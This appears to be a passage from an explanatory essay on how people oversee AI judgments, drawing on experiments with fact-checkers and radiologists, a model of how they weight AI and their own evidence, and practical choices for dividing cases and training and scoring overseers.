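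In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But when the AI gave a probability of 50%, which is no help, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

This may have happened because people gave the AI's estimate too little weight or their own research too much. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the two explanations and found that it was mostly the second. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their doubts about the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The raw answers also showed overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that people rated as certainly false were true.

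*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. In the November 2025 revision, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their assessments on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve them, which shows that people can contribute information an AI lacks.

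Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments about 18% closer to the AI's. This made the assessments more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. According to the researchers' model, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, which may itself sometimes be wrong.

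A simple model shows how the two groups could go wrong in different ways. If true and false cases are equally common and two pieces of evidence are independent, an ideal reasoner multiplies the odds from each. To describe people who aren't ideal, economists raise each term to a power:

combined odds = (AI's odds)ᵇ × (own odds)ᶜ

A power of 1 is ideal. A lower power gives the evidence too little weight, and a higher one gives it too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.8 and *c* at 1.6 for the fact-checkers, and *b* at 0.26 and *c* at 0.87 for the radiologists.

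Suppose the AI's odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a claim and a person's own evidence gives odds of 5 to 2 against it. The table shows how likely each kind of reasoner would then think the claim is.

| | Weight on the AI (*b*) | Weight on own evidence (*c*) | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| Fact-checker | 0.8 | 1.6 | 41% |
| Fact-checker without overconfidence | 0.8 | 1 | 55% |
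| Fact-checker who weights the AI correctly | 1 | 1.6 | 48% |
| Radiologist | 0.26 | 0.87 | 39% |
| Radiologist who weights the AI correctly | 1 | 0.87 | 64% |

The fact-checker and the radiologist both wrongly reject the claim. Greater respect for the AI would change the radiologist's answer, but the fact-checker would need to doubt their own research more. A warning about the AI's mistakes would make both of their judgments worse. The example leaves out the overlap between the radiologist's evidence and the AI's, which would reduce the weight the AI's answer deserves.

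Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a guess, because it rests on one study of each group, with very different tasks. Still, an employer can't assume that overseers' main problem is trusting machines too much.

These findings also don't rule out carelessness. Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI expressed certainty than when it expressed complete uncertainty. People can check an answer less closely because the AI seems confident, and still give that answer too little weight when they disagree with it.

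### Dividing the cases between people and AI

If people add little where an AI is confident and a lot where it is unsure, an employer could divide the cases between them. In the best division Agarwal and colleagues found for their fact-checkers, the AI alone decides statements it rates less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true, and people who can see the AI's estimate decide the rest.

They then tested this policy and several others on about 2,000 new participants. The figure for the AI alone comes from its own estimates.

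| Policy | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than having people check everything. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases made little difference, because an estimate near 50% contains little information. In the radiology experiment, uncertain predictions made radiologists' decisions worse, and the researchers concluded that either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone.

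The policy depends on the AI's confidence estimates accurately predicting when it is likely to be wrong. If its confidence is misplaced, nobody will see its worst mistakes. Even with well-calibrated estimates, the published figures imply that the AI would be wrong in about one in seven of the cases it handles alone. An employer who adopted this policy would therefore need people to check a random sample of the cases in which the AI is confident.

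The law may also limit how far decisions can be automated. Article 14 doesn't appear to require a person to approve each output, except for biometric matches, but EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. That restriction might apply to refusing a loan, but not to fact-checking.

People can improve less on an AI's judgments as the AI becomes more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% for the older GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy to 86.7%. Having people decide every statement with Sol's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

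Those predictions assume that people respond to an AI's estimates as they did in 2024. They may also overstate how much people contribute. The researchers examined 20 of the statements that Sol was marked wrong on and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. On this task, then, a person who could overrule the AI on every case would mostly introduce errors. Tasks in which people have information of their own, such as a patient's history, are more promising.

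### One belief for many tasks

A single figure for an AI's accuracy can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives an example from the company's own research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

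Suppose an overseer receives 100 monitoring results and 100 pieces of code, and has time only to accept or reject them unread. The agents succeed 52% of the time overall. If the overseer knows only this average, the options are to accept everything, which means 96 mistakes (21 bad monitoring results and 75 bad pieces of code), or to reject everything, which means rejecting 104 good results. An overseer who knows the success rate for each kind of task can accept the monitoring results and reject the code, which reduces the mistakes to 46 (21 bad monitoring results accepted and 25 good pieces of code rejected).

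No general belief about AI could do as well, whether it came from *2001* or from a careful reading of the average. Someone who considers AI almost infallible will accept too much code, and someone who considers it unreliable will reject good monitoring. Any such belief would also soon be out of date. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

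The same can be true within a single task. Vicente and Matute's AI was right 83% of the time overall, but it was always right on five kinds of image and always wrong on a sixth. Participants who knew which kind it got wrong could have used the AI perfectly.

More categories require more data, however. An employer may need about 100 checked outputs in each category to estimate the success rate to within 10 percentage points. A busy department may be able to keep only ten or twenty broad categories up to date.

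### Choices for a role

Four choices follow for anyone who sets up an oversight job. No experiment in a real workplace fully supports any of them, so the table separates what researchers have tested from what is only a reasonable inference.

| Choice | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Tell overseers how accurate the AI is on each task | One overall figure prevented harm from a poor adviser | Separate figures for each task work better than one |
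| Ask for a first judgment before showing the output | Results are mixed | It helps when the overseer has real skill and enough time |
| Have overseers practise on known errors, with feedback | Feedback during a task helped people resist wrong answers | The benefit lasts once the practice ends |
| Score wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately | Only as a research measure | It discourages people from accepting or rejecting everything |

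**Accuracy by task.** A useful figure would be specific and dated, such as "right on 93 of the last 100 scans of this type", and it should be correct. Vicente and Matute stress that warnings need to match a system's real performance, because an exaggerated warning can create undeserved distrust. A reliable probability for each output is even more informative, where the AI can give one, though the fact-checkers had this and still gave their own views too much weight.

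Asking overseers for their own judgment before they see the AI's may make them defer to it less, but it isn't enough by itself. The participants in the lie-detection experiment all guessed before they saw the AI's choice, and those with the worst adviser still switched often enough to end up worse off. Committing to an answer could also entrench the kind of overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found. This step makes most sense where the overseer knows things that the AI doesn't, such as a patient's history. A driver can't do it, and it would waste time on cases that the AI handles better alone.

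**Practice with feedback.** Jones and colleagues found that feedback can cause over-reliance if the AI has made no mistakes so far. Practice cases therefore have to include errors. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a random set of 20 cases has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and trainees who got such a set would conclude that the system doesn't fail. Trainers should deliberately include errors, particularly plausible ones, and tell trainees how rare errors are in ordinary use.

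General teaching about AI is less certain to help. The West Point study couldn't show that training was what protected the cadets from wrong advice. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether people can learn to weigh an AI's information against their own.

**Scoring both kinds of error.** An overseer can get a perfect score by rejecting everything if the employer counts only missed errors, or by accepting everything if it counts only finished cases. Vicente and Matute also suggest that people may follow an AI against their own judgment to avoid blame for contradicting it. Scoring wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately would show whether an overseer accepts or rejects too much, and the employer could decide in advance how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

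A good AI makes few errors, so an employer has few chances to measure how well an overseer catches them. Suppose an overseer accepts about 40% of wrong outputs. To measure that rate to within 10 percentage points, the employer needs to observe the overseer handling about 92 wrong outputs. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that takes about 920 cases. Planting known errors among the real cases would greatly reduce the number needed, provided someone removes the errors before they affect a patient or a borrower. To find correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejected, the employer also has to follow up some of the rejections. In lending, a second officer might review a sample of the recommendations that the first overruled.
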